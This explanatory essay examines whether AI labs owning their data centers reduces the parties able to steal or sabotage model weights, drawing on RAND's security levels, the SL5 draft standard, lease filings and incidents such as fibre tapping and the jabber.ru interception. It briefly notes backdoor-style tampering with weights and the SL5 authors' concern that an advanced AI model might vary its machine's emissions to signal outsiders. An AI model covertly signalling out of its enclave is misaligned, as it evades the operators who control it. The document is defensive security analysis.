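# Whether self-owned data centers shrink the trusted computing base relative to operator-run compute

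## What a trusted computing base is and what has to be protected

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the part of a system that its security depends on. The term comes from US government computer security of the late 1970s and the 1980s, when engineers used it for the portion of an operating system that had to work correctly to keep secrets safe. It also applies to the data centers where AI labs train and run their models. Model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, are the most valuable target for theft there, because anyone who copies them has the model.

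Many labs rent operator-run compute, meaning that another company runs the servers or the building for them. In a self-owned facility, the lab owns the building and the machines, although a contractor may still run them day to day. Moving model weights into such a facility removes some companies from the list of parties that could betray the lab, but it adds builders, equipment suppliers and staff whom the previous operator used to choose and supervise. Whether the list gets shorter depends on who belongs on it, and computer scientists developed a fairly precise test for that decades ago.

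### Who belongs in the base

In a November 1979 report for MITRE, a US research organisation, G. H. Nibaldi defined the TCB as the "totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". The better-known definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which engineers call the Orange Book. It defines the TCB as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware as well as software, that together enforce a security policy, meaning the organisation's rules on who may do what with its information. The Orange Book also requires designers to draw the TCB's boundary so that the elements outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection".

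*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) separates a small amount of hardware and software that security depends on from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. One of its examples is a message with a digital signature. The recipient can check the signature, so nobody who controls the disk or the network that carried the message can pass off a forgery, and neither belongs in the trusted computing base. A fault outside the base can still make the system refuse access that it should have granted, but it cannot make the system grant access that it should have refused, a property the paper calls "fail-secure". This difference matters for data centers because a supplier able to stop a cluster may have no way of reading what is on it.

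These definitions list mechanisms and leave out people, but enforcement depends on people too. According to the Orange Book glossary, correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, added setup information to the base and conceded that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way into a system, though he kept human and physical security out of that paper. Gribble (2001), in a university lecture, included "wetware" (people) in the base and noted that someone who types a password is trusting the keyboard's manufacturer. For a data center, only a definition that includes people makes sense, since a technician with a key to the room can do as much harm as a flaw in the operating system. The TCB here therefore means the hardware, software, people and organisations whose failure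 or betrayal could break a stated security property.

The word "trusted" misleads newcomers. A contractor is trusted in this sense if it could break the property, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. By contrast, in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a trusted system is one that people believe to be secure. A lab that wants a smaller base is trying to reduce the number of parties that could do harm.

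A trusted computing base (TCB) has no fixed boundary, because it depends on the security policy. The National Research Council compared security to legality: a system is secure only relative to some specification, just as an act can be legal in Britain and illegal in the United States. In Lampson's example of an office network, if the policy is only that machines may reach the web and nothing may come in from outside, the TCB is the firewall and its setup. If the policy also forbids running software from the internet, the TCB includes the browser's code and settings too, even though the wiring hasn't changed.

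The boundary of an AI cluster's trusted computing base is meaningful only once one has named the asset, the property to preserve and the adversary. The adversary is the easiest of these to forget. The US research organisation RAND (2024) lists bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates among the ways to steal model weights, and a night guard who would turn away an ordinary thief may not hold out against an intelligence service that uses all three.

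### What can go wrong with the weights

Security engineers usually sort the properties into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality, which Lampson calls secrecy, concerns who can read information, so someone who copies the weights breaks it. Integrity concerns who can change information and how. Altering the weights breaks it, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour or to make the model quietly worse. Availability concerns whether users can get at the information promptly, and it is the only one of the three that a power cut affects.

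How much attention integrity and availability deserve is debatable. RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, though it granted that integrity and availability also matter. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry project on data-center security, has argued for taking sabotage seriously. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) argued that once AI models do much of the work of AI research, even a rival that has already caught up has a steeply growing incentive to damage its competitor's models, perhaps so gradually that nobody notices for some time. Her argument relies on a forecast about automated research, but if she is right, a supplier that cannot read the weights may still belong in the trusted computing base because it could corrupt them.

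RAND put the weights first partly for economic reasons. Weights are the product of the computing power, data and algorithmic work behind a model, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which he might be able to infer from them, and enough computing power to run the model. Thiergart adds that the thief can also strip out the safety training. The defenders' one advantage is that frontier weights run to terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to spot or block than the leak of an architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

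The weights are stored on disk, sent between machines or sites, and held in the memory of accelerators while the model runs. Accelerators are the specialised chips, such as GPUs, that do the arithmetic. Encryption protects weights well in storage and in transit, because someone who steals a drive or taps a cable can't read them without the key. During computation, however, the chip normally works on unencrypted weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for the best-defended data centers, therefore calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and the memory where data are unencrypted. Access to a running accelerator, or to the software that feeds it, is more valuable to a thief than encrypted drives.

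Stray copies of model weights also have to be protected. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, and moving a lab's servers into its own building does not protect those copies.

### The layers of a cluster

Most of the places where someone could interfere with a cluster are in its building, power and cooling plant, racks, servers and accelerators. The building has fences, locks and guards to keep people away from the machines. The power and cooling plant supplies electricity to the halls and removes heat. Its failure mainly affects availability, but Thiergart and colleagues also want dedicated power conditioning because an eavesdropper can learn something from the electricity a computer draws. The halls contain racks, metal frames that each hold several servers, where technicians handle the equipment. Each server's board has ordinary processors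 and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can control the server remotely even when the server is off. The accelerators have their own fast memory, which holds the unencrypted weights during a run.

Several networks connect the machines. One links the accelerators at very high speed, another brings in data and jobs, and a separate out-of-band network lets administrators reach the BMCs, switches and power gear. Every server's host software includes an operating system, drivers and often a hypervisor, which divides one machine among several customers or jobs. A scheduler assigns jobs to servers across the whole cluster, so whoever controls it may be able to start a job that reads the weights. The last component is the set of cryptographic keys that decrypt stored weights and sign the code the machines will accept. Someone with the keys needs little more than a copy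 of the encrypted file to read the weights. A different company may control each layer.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a layer must resist attack depends on the attacker. RAND defined five security levels according to the attacker that a system at each level should withstand, and Thiergart's project has since adopted this scale. Before defining the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and listed 38 attack routes in nine categories.

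| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; data centers of cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers; guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights; two independent security layers |
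| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Confidential computing, which is added at SL4, uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's operator.

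RAND's claims are weaker for the higher security levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely" stop amateurs, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority state operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. No lab had published anything to confirm this, and the labs' security levels may well have changed since.

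### The SL5 Standard draft

Thiergart and colleagues have tried to turn the top level, SL5, into a standard that a builder could follow. They published version 0.1, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. It is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and hardware procurement. They want labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

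The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner. Its participants include decision-makers from AI labs, data-center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft's acknowledgments name security chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI and the data-center company Fluidstack, with a caveat that being named does not imply endorsement. Their expertise is useful, but their involvement also means that organisations a lab would have to trust helped shape the requirements.

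The adversary in the draft is comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they can use state infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. The draft's goal is to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the model weights, the models' inputs and outputs, and research software against this adversary.

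In their design, the lab trains its models and uses them internally on an SL5 Network, which is cut off from all external networks. Weight Enclaves inside this network are the only systems with direct access to the weights. Each enclave stays within a single facility and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. A physical cap on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights in even if the other measures fail. A Red Zone is any physical area where machines may process or store protected information, and it is built to an applicable part of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for secure rooms. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information but may be in the same building.

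Because Red and Black Zones can share a building, knowing who owns it is not enough to identify which parties are in the trusted computing base. Under the proposal, how much of ICD 705 a lab applies to its physical security would depend on whether it fears only theft or sabotage as well. The organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the facility, so its security would depend on that person's care as much as on a landlord's.

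### How many parties, and how likely each is to fail

Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, advised designers to keep a TCB small and simple and to validate each component carefully. For any data center, these instructions correspond to how many parties are in the base and how likely each is to fail or turn hostile. The earlier Orange Book also favoured a small TCB, warning that confidence in a TCB becomes harder to justify as the amount of code in it grows. Lampson added that when an organisation installs several different systems with access to the same critical data, a targeted attacker needs a flaw in only one of them.

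Some arithmetic shows how the two quantities interact. Suppose that any one of *n* parties could leak the weights alone, that party *i* does so in a given year with probability *pᵢ*, and that the parties fail independently. The chance of a leak is then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*),

which for small probabilities is close to their sum. Ten parties at 0.5% each give about 4.9%. Four parties at 2% each give about 7.8%. These percentages are purely illustrative, but they show that a base less than half the size can be some 60% more likely to leak.

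Real parties do not fail independently, because two contractors may hire from the same agency or buy the same faulty firmware. Some parties cannot leak the weights alone, because a rule requires two people to act together and an attacker would have to win over both. Every *pᵢ* also depends on the adversary, so the same four companies can form a base that is sound against criminals but weak against a state.

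A lab can end up with a smaller but weaker trusted computing base, most obviously through inexperience. RAND advises organisations at SL1 to rely on existing security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new vulnerabilities than to fix old ones. It also notes that these organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers. This advice is for modest security budgets. RAND's SL5 benchmark instead puts strong limits on outside suppliers. For example, the organisation would accept only hardware and software that it had developed itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source.

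## List who owns, runs and can touch the cluster

Counting the parties in a trusted computing base starts with a list of who does what, and the word "owner" hides most of that list. Owning a cluster bundles seven roles, and a lab can hold each one itself or leave it to another company:

- Title to the land and building. The land can have a different owner from the building.
- Finance. Banks and investors pay for the site or the machines and usually take a claim on them in return.
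- Facility operation. The facility operator runs the guards, badges, cameras, power and cooling. It may also offer remote hands, meaning staff who do physical work on a customer's equipment on request.
- Title to the servers. The lab may have bought them, or it may rent them from a cloud company or a finance company.
- Server administration. Administrators install firmware and operating systems, replace broken parts and control the machines remotely through their BMCs.
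- The cloud control plane. This software assigns machines to customers or jobs, starts and erases them, and determines who may log in.
- Custody of the encryption keys for the stored weights.

The roles can easily be split among several companies. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes an August 2025 lease of one of the developer's buildings to CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters. One Applied Digital subsidiary owns the land and leases it to another, which is the building's landlord. A Japanese bank, Sumitomo Mitsui, holds a construction mortgage as agent for the lenders. CoreWeave rents six data halls with 25 megawatts of power each. The landlord provides the guards, card readers and cameras and maintains the backup power and liquid cooling, while CoreWeave maintains its own equipment. A lab that rented servers there would own neither the building nor the machines. It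 would also have no contract with the guards, since the landlord's obligations under the lease are to CoreWeave alone.

### From a shared cloud to a self-run campus

A lab has the least control in a shared public cloud. *Cloud a viable choice amidst uncertain AI returns* (Rogers, 2025) describes a customer who sets up virtual machines with GPUs through a web portal, trains a model on them and downloads the result. The cloud company administers the physical servers and the hypervisor, and it often holds the encryption keys. In a reserved single-tenant cloud, no other customer shares the lab's machines, but the cloud company's administrators have the same access as in a shared cloud.

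The cloud company may itself be renting. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, rents computing capacity from CoreWeave and provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. A lab that signs a contract with a large cloud company therefore can't tell from the contract whose servers it will use or whose building they are in.

Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave rent out bare-metal servers, which are whole machines with no hypervisor. This removes one layer of the provider's software, but CoreWeave still manages the hardware, the service that assigns jobs to machines, and the data processing units, which are separate chips that handle networking and keep customers apart. Lockwood reports in online notes that customers rent a whole cluster for four years on average, after which CoreWeave reuses the GPUs for inference (running finished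 models). When its rental ended, a lab would depend on CoreWeave to erase anything it had left on the machines.

Under colocation, the lab brings its own servers and rents space, power and cooling in another company's building. It administers the machines itself, though the colocation company's technicians may do routine repairs. The colocation company doesn't always own the building. Telx's *Master Datacenter Lease* (2011) shows Telx, a colocation company, renting its Dallas rooms from a Digital Realty partnership, so a Telx customer there kept its servers in rooms run by one company in a building controlled by another.

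A lab with more money can have a developer build to order and then lease the whole building. The lab runs the machines, and the lease determines who runs everything around them. In *Data Center Lease Considerations*, real-estate lawyers Bishop and Kuschel (2026) describe three common ways to divide the work. The landlord may maintain everything except the tenant's property, which suits a tenant with no experience of running a data center. The landlord may instead maintain the structure, building systems and common areas and leave the tenant's premises to the tenant, although some tenants then hire a landlord affiliate for the day-to-day work. Or the tenant may take on nearly everything, which some tenants choose in order to keep the landlord out once the shell of the building is up. Bishop and Kuschel advise tenants to negotiate, before signing, the right to replace a hired operator, though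 a landlord who earns money from running the building may resist.

The term "joint venture" indicates only who shares the investment. Bisnow's *AI Startup CoreWeave's IPO Filing Reveals Its Data Center Footprint's Growth* describes a venture between two data-center companies and an investment firm to build sites for CoreWeave, their customer. But in New Jersey, CoreWeave is itself a partner in a venture to acquire and develop a campus, and its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) mentions the company's exposure to the construction costs. In either case, one would have to read the operating agreement to find out whose staff run the data halls.

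A lab that owns its campus can choose who fills every other role. If it hires a facilities contractor, that company's guards and engineers get the access badges that a landlord's staff would have had. If the lab employs the guards and engineers itself, it fills every role on the list, though it may still need outside finance.

The table shows who usually holds each role. A contract can change any entry. "Backers" are lenders and investors.

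| Arrangement | Land and building | Finance | Facility operation | Server title | Server administration | Control plane | Keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared public cloud | Cloud company or landlord | Their backers | Cloud company or landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company or lab |
| Reserved single-tenant cloud | Cloud company or landlord | Their backers | Cloud company or landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company or lab |
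| Bare-metal rental | Landlord | Backers of landlord and GPU cloud | Landlord | GPU cloud | GPU cloud, partly lab | GPU cloud | GPU cloud or lab |
| Colocation | Colocation company or its landlord | Their backers; lab's for servers | Colocation company | Lab | Lab, perhaps with remote hands | Lab | Lab |
| Built-to-order lease | Developer | Developer's backers; lab's for servers | Developer or lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
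| Joint venture | Venture | Partners and lenders | Depends on agreement | Venture or a partner | Depends on agreement | Depends on agreement | Depends on agreement |
| Self-owned, contractor-run | Lab | Lab's backers | Contractor | Lab | Lab or contractor | Lab | Lab |
| Self-owned, self-run | Lab | Lab's backers | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |

The entries for the shared and reserved clouds are identical because reserving hardware only changes which other customers are on it. For a lab inside Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, "lab" and "cloud company" may be two departments of one firm.

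### Why a deed opens no doors

Legal title is a right that a court will enforce, but it doesn't by itself give the owner physical access or login credentials. In the Applied Digital lease, the landlord promises CoreWeave the use of its halls "without hindrance from Landlord". The landlord also gives up its lien on CoreWeave's equipment, which might otherwise have let it hold the servers as security for unpaid rent. If the bank forecloses on the building, CoreWeave keeps possession as long as it isn't in default, so the bank could come to own the building without any of its staff entering a data hall.

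The people who operate the facility have access to the cluster even if their employer owns none of it. Guards control who enters, and the engineers who service the power units and cooling loops may have to work close to the racks. Anyone at a rack can pull out a drive or plug in a device.

Working remotely, server administrators can replace a machine's firmware or boot it from software they choose, and on an ordinary server they can read the weights while a job is running. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that a compromise of the management plane, which includes the BMCs and the tools for firmware and job control, can spread across a cluster. The foundation studied only training sites with one tenant and one owner, so its warning applies even to the simplest ownership arrangement.

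Ownership does matter, but its effects are slower. An owner may be able to replace the operator, or sell to someone who will. CoreWeave's lease therefore forbids the landlord to come under the control of a CoreWeave competitor. The lease also lets the landlord dispose of equipment left by a departing tenant as it likes, if it gives notice and nobody collects the equipment within 30 days. A lab that left unencrypted drives behind could give the landlord access to model weights it previously had no way to read.

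Governments can also act through the companies that hold these roles. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats ownership and operational control as separate issues, and warns that a host country may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. Such an order is most useful against a company that administers servers or holds keys. A landlord with no access to the machines has little to disclose, though it could let officials into the building.

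### Filling in the table from public documents

Filling in a row usually takes several documents. Securities filings are the best starting point for the building and its financing, since an attached lease names the landlord, who maintains what, and often the bank. Press releases name investors and builders. Job advertisements help show who fills the operational roles. A company advertising for technicians to replace accelerators at a named site probably administers the servers there, and one advertising for engineers for the chillers and generators probably operates the facility. An advertisement can't rule out contractors working alongside the company's own staff.

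The "Los Angeles County Enterprise Data Center" is about 4,800 square feet of data hall in El Segundo, with 870 kilowatts of power and 29 cross connects (cables that link a customer to a network carrier or another customer), according to the county's letter *Five-Year License Agreement* (2026). The county uses all of this under a licence that it has to renew, so the site belongs in the colocation row despite its name. The letter's subject line doesn't identify who administers the servers, so it would make sense to check the county's technician vacancies before entering "county" in that column.

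The company that installs a lock may have no say over who can open it. For example, the *Lease Agreement Between Tarantula Ventures LLC and Rackspace US, Inc* requires the landlord to deliver office space with a card reader that admits only people on a "Tenant Access List". Applied Digital redacted the clause on the landlord's own access to CoreWeave's space and left out the schedule that governs it. The public text shows that the landlord runs the building, but not when its staff may enter a hall, so the table should record that as unknown.

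Possessives cause the most common mistakes about ownership. When CoreWeave filed to go public, Fortune (2025) wrote of "its 32 data centers", but Bisnow's coverage of the same filing reported that CoreWeave leased all of them from other companies. In the Applied Digital lease, "Tenant's Personal Property" includes third parties' machines that are there to serve the tenant. A data center among a company's assets is also weak evidence that the company holds the deed, because Bishop and Kuschel note that accountants may raise the question of consolidation when a tenant takes on nearly all the work of running a leased building.

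"Operate" can refer to the building or to the servers. CoreWeave writes in its annual report that "We operate a distributed and interconnected portfolio of data centers". In the risk factors, where companies warn investors about potential problems, it writes that "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities". Both statements can be true if CoreWeave runs the servers and its landlords run the buildings. In its earlier prospectus, which Bisnow quotes, CoreWeave wrote that it might not control the generators and fuel tanks, depending on the lease. The risk factors are usually the better guide to who operates what.

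"Dedicated" is even more ambiguous. Rogers defines a dedicated cluster as servers that an enterprise owns and operates in a data center of its choice, which covers colocation. Later in the same article, he says the benefit of dedicated infrastructure is having data in a data center that the enterprise "fully controls, owns and operates", which colocation doesn't provide. Cloud companies also sell "dedicated" servers that they own and administer but reserve for one customer. The word might describe almost any row of the table, so a reader who sees it in an announcement needs to ask what is reserved for the lab and who administers it.

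### A worked row for a hypothetical lab

Lab H is hypothetical, and so are all the documents in this example. It announces that it will "operate our own dedicated data center" in Ohio. A reader who wants to know who can reach the weights might fill in the row like this:

| Role | Holder | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and building | A developer's subsidiary | Lease in the developer's securities filing |
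| Finance | A bank for the building; a finance company for the servers | Mortgage clause in the lease; public notice of the finance company's claim |
| Facility operation | The developer | Lease terms on guards, power and cooling |
| Server title | The finance company | The same notice, which describes an equipment lease |
| Server administration | Lab H, perhaps with the server maker's engineers | Lab H's advertisements for technicians; the maker's press release about on-site service |
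| Control plane | Lab H | Advertisements for engineers to run its job scheduler |
| Keys | Lab H, by its own account | Lab H's security page |

Lab H owns neither the building nor the servers. The announcement is still defensible because Lab H runs the machines and nobody else uses them. The arrangement is a built-to-order lease, except that Lab H leases the servers too.

Lab H's administrators have access to the machines, and the developer's guards and engineers can get physically close to them. The server maker's engineers may have access as well. A press release promises "on-site service", which could mean they swap failed parts under escort or log in to the BMCs whenever they like, so this is the entry to ask Lab H about. The evidence on the keys is also thin, since it is only Lab H's word. The bank's and the finance company's claims matter mainly if someone stops paying.

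Suppose Lab H now buys the building and pays the developer to keep running it. Lab H becomes the owner and its lenders probably replace the bank, but every guard and engineer keeps a badge. If Lab H had instead kept the lease and taken over the guarding and maintenance itself, those people would have lost their badges even though the developer still owned the building.

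## Separate the suppliers who could take the weights from those who could only stop the machines

Lab H's row listed the people who could reach its machines but left out the power company, the water utility and the fibre carriers, although the cluster would not run for long without them. Adding these suppliers makes the list much longer, but most of them could not access the weights.

We can sort suppliers by what each could do if it were hostile tomorrow: read the weights, alter the training run, or only halt it. "Hostile" covers a company that has turned against the lab, been hacked by spies, or been compelled by a court. "Tomorrow" limits the supplier to the access, equipment and passwords it already has. Without that limit, the test wouldn't separate suppliers, because any company could eventually arrange a break-in.

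A party that could read or copy the weights is a confidentiality dependency, while one that could stop the cluster but not read the weights is an availability dependency. Some parties could alter the run without reading anything, and they need a separate label if the lab fears the gradual sabotage that Thiergart described.

The answers below are for an ordinary commercial site.

| Party | Read the weights? | Alter the run? | Halt it? |
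| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric utility | No, apart from leakage through power lines | Random faults at most | Yes, once the backup fails |
| Water and cooling suppliers | No | No, but they can slow it | Yes |
| Generator fuel supplier | No | No | Only during a power failure |
| Fibre carrier | Only if it can defeat or bypass encryption | Same condition | It can cut the site off |
| Building-control vendor | Only if its system reaches the servers or the locks | Same condition | Yes |
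| Fire-suppression contractor | Only while its staff are in the halls | Same condition | Yes |
| Guards | Yes, if they let in someone with the skill | Same condition | Yes |
| Landlord | Depends on what its staff can open | Same condition | Yes |

"Halt" includes slowing down. Accelerators slow down when they overheat, so a hostile cooling contractor could lengthen a training run by weeks while everything appeared to work. Fire suppression can also do more harm than a pause would. When Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services sites in the Middle East in March 2026, the suppression systems caused additional water damage, according to Brookings.

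### The fibre between Google's data centers

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ were copying data as it travelled between Google's and Yahoo's data centers. One document listed more than 181 million new records in 30 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013). The documents described collection from fibre-optic lines and didn't mention the NSA getting into a data center. Google said it was unaware of the activity.

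The companies' data centers had full-time security, heat sensors and iris scanners. *NSA may have tapped data on cables* reported that people who knew the companies' infrastructure believed the spies had targeted the cables between the buildings. Carriers such as Level 3 owned those cables, and the data on them was unencrypted. Nobody has confirmed the method, and Level 3 did not directly answer when asked whether it had provided access. The digital-rights group EFF thought the companies had probably left the data unencrypted because they regarded dedicated private links as secure. But a carrier could still own the fibre in those links, because "private" described only who used it.

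By the hostile-supplier test, the two companies depended on their carriers for confidentiality, even though their data centers were very well guarded. Google was already encrypting more of its links when the story broke. *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* (Lidzborski, 2014) announced in March 2014 that Gmail now encrypted every message moving between Google's data centers. Google did not have to buy the cables to keep carriers from reading these messages. A carrier that copied all the traffic would get unreadable data and some idea of how much was moving and when.

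### The interception of jabber.ru

Encryption keeps a carrier out only if each end knows whose key it is using. Websites and messaging services usually prove that a key is theirs with a certificate, a signed file that ties the key to a domain name. In October 2023 the administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service hosted by Hetzner and Linode, received a notice that a certificate had expired, but none of the certificates on the server had. According to The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*, someone between the users and the server had been presenting a different certificate and had forgotten to renew it. Investigators confirmed 90 days of interception and suspected up to six months.

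*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* says the attack relied on the hosting companies intercepting traffic to the machines and on the attacker obtaining an unauthorised "domain-validated" certificate. An issuer of these certificates checks only that the applicant controls the domain, and someone who controls the traffic to its server can often pass that check. Without breaking into the server, the interceptor could then decrypt each message, read or change it, and send it on. It could also download users' stored message histories.

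Jabber.ru had moved its servers to Germany to escape Russian surveillance. The investigators believed the German authorities had forced both hosts to set up the tap. They thought an intrusion into both hosts' networks was much less likely, but couldn't rule it out. Neither the hosts nor the government had responded to The Record when it published.

If jabber.ru had owned its building, it would not have had to rely on Hetzner and Linode, but a carrier just outside the fence would have been about as well placed to intercept its traffic. A lab can close this particular gap by installing its own keys at both ends of a link and refusing any others, whoever owns the building.

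A customer can find it hard to learn which supplier was responsible. In 2013 the FBI tapped Lavabit, Snowden's email provider, after its founder Ladar Levison was slow to help. According to Perlroth and Markoff, Levison couldn't tell whether the tap was at Level 3, which sold him bandwidth, or in the Dallas facility that housed his servers. When he asked, he learned only that the facility's manager could not speak with him. A lab that doesn't count its own government as an adversary can disregard this case, but it would still have to consider what a foreign government could demand from a carrier or landlord abroad.

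### Cloudflare's power failure

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, rents about a tenth of the capacity of a data center that Flexential runs near Portland, Oregon. On 2 November 2023 the building lost all power. Cloudflare (2023) published an account two days later and marked parts of it as informed speculation because Flexential had not yet explained those events.

Unplanned maintenance by the electric utility shut down one of the site's power feeds, and Flexential started its generators. Almost three hours later, a fault on a utility transformer tripped the protective equipment, which disconnected the remaining feed and all ten generators. The batteries should have lasted about ten minutes, but Cloudflare's machines started failing after four. Flexential employees told Cloudflare unofficially that someone had to restart the generators by hand, that the access-control system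 had no battery backup, and that the overnight shift consisted of security staff and a technician who was one week into the job. Flexential restarted the generators about an hour after the failure, but then found that Cloudflare's circuit breakers were faulty and that it had too few spares. Cloudflare had clean power again about eleven hours after the site lost power, but did not restore every service until 4 November.

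Cloudflare depended on the utility only for availability throughout the outage. The company lost hours of service and some analytics data, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone read its files. Flexential is harder to classify because it could only stop the machines as an electricity supplier, but it also controlled the doors and employed the people who replaced the breakers.

The suppliers were also less independent of one another than they appeared. According to Cloudflare, Flexential took part in a programme that let the utility run the site's generators to support the grid, in return for helping maintain them and supplying the fuel. Cloudflare could find no record that Flexential had told it about this, and didn't know whether the programme was active that day. A tenant who listed the utility, the generators and the fuel as three separate safeguards would have missed that all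 three depended on the same company.

### How "only halt it" turns into access

Power and cooling equipment increasingly shares software with the servers. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes infrastructure-management programs that use readings from both the building and the machines to find racks with spare capacity, calculate how much power each server needs and map the electrical load. If an installer gets those readings by connecting the program to the out-of-band network, someone who hacks the cooling vendor has a route towards the servers' management controllers. Connecting the program to the door locks would create a physical route as well. The vendor's place in the table therefore depends on the wiring, which an engineer can change in an afternoon.

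IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. The hostile-supplier test can't catch such tampering by itself, because the lab would be assessing only the access it thinks the supplier has.

A computer's radio emissions and variations in its power draw can also reveal secrets to an eavesdropper, even without a network connection. The trade magazine Power Systems Design considers radio waves the lesser problem because they weaken with distance. Power cables and building-management wires can pick up the same signals and carry them far beyond the building. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and notes that proprietary designs make the hardware hard for outsiders to study.

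An eavesdropper on the power line mainly threatens encryption keys, because they are much smaller than the weights. At an illustrative leak rate of 1,000 bits a second, one terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to escape. A 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second, though extracting one in practice may require many measurements.

An outage also brings in people who would normally stay outside. The search for breakers at Flexential happened under severe time pressure, which makes it hard to check a contractor's background. Cloudflare then had to rebuild its servers, at ten minutes to two hours each, because it couldn't be sure what state the power cuts had left them in. An intruder posing as an electrician would have a good chance of going unnoticed during such work, and some of the machines he reached would be about to restart.

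People also drop their defences to get a service running again. When Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025, some of its customers routed around it to keep their sites online, which removed a layer of protection. Krebs on Security (2025) quoted a warning that attackers could see these changes in public internet records and launch new attacks on those sites. An AI lab with a dead cluster might similarly be tempted to copy its weights to whatever rented machines were available.

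Finally, a supplier that can only stop the machines could threaten to do so to get access to them. A landlord that controls the electricity could demand that its staff inspect the racks, and a lab in the middle of an expensive training run might agree before a court could hear the case. The lab would at least know that it had granted access. Brookings similarly warns that countries hosting a large share of US AI infrastructure could gain "structural leverage" in a diplomatic dispute, because moving the data centers would cost so much.

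### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues treat power, cables and radio emissions as possible routes for theft. Red Zones, the hardened areas for protected information, must have radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning. The barrier must remain intact wherever a pipe, duct or power cable passes through the wall, and all equipment must use wired connections.

Inside the Weight Enclaves, machines that process the protected models also go in shielded racks. These must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. One reason for the extra layer is that the authors think an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to communicate with someone outside. They haven't settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

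When traffic from a Weight Enclave leaves a Red Zone, it must travel through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms. The usual rules for US government secure rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. A lab could lay such conduit between two buildings on a campus, but laying it across several states would be much harder.

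For longer links within the SL5 Network, the draft requires at least two encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers, so that an eavesdropper has to defeat both. If each device had a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed the traffic, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be 0.01%. Buying from two manufacturers makes independence more plausible, since two identical boxes would have identical flaws. The second encryptor also makes the link less reliable, because the link goes down when either device fails and blocks traffic. If each were out of service 0.1% of the time, the link would be down nearly 0.2% of the time. The draft lists backup arrangements for encryptors that block traffic on failure as an open question.

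They are also unsure whether even several encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state. For now they forbid direct network connections between Weight Enclaves at different sites. They require any transfer too large for an enclave's cap on outgoing data to go by encrypted physical media, such as drives in a guarded vehicle, and concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

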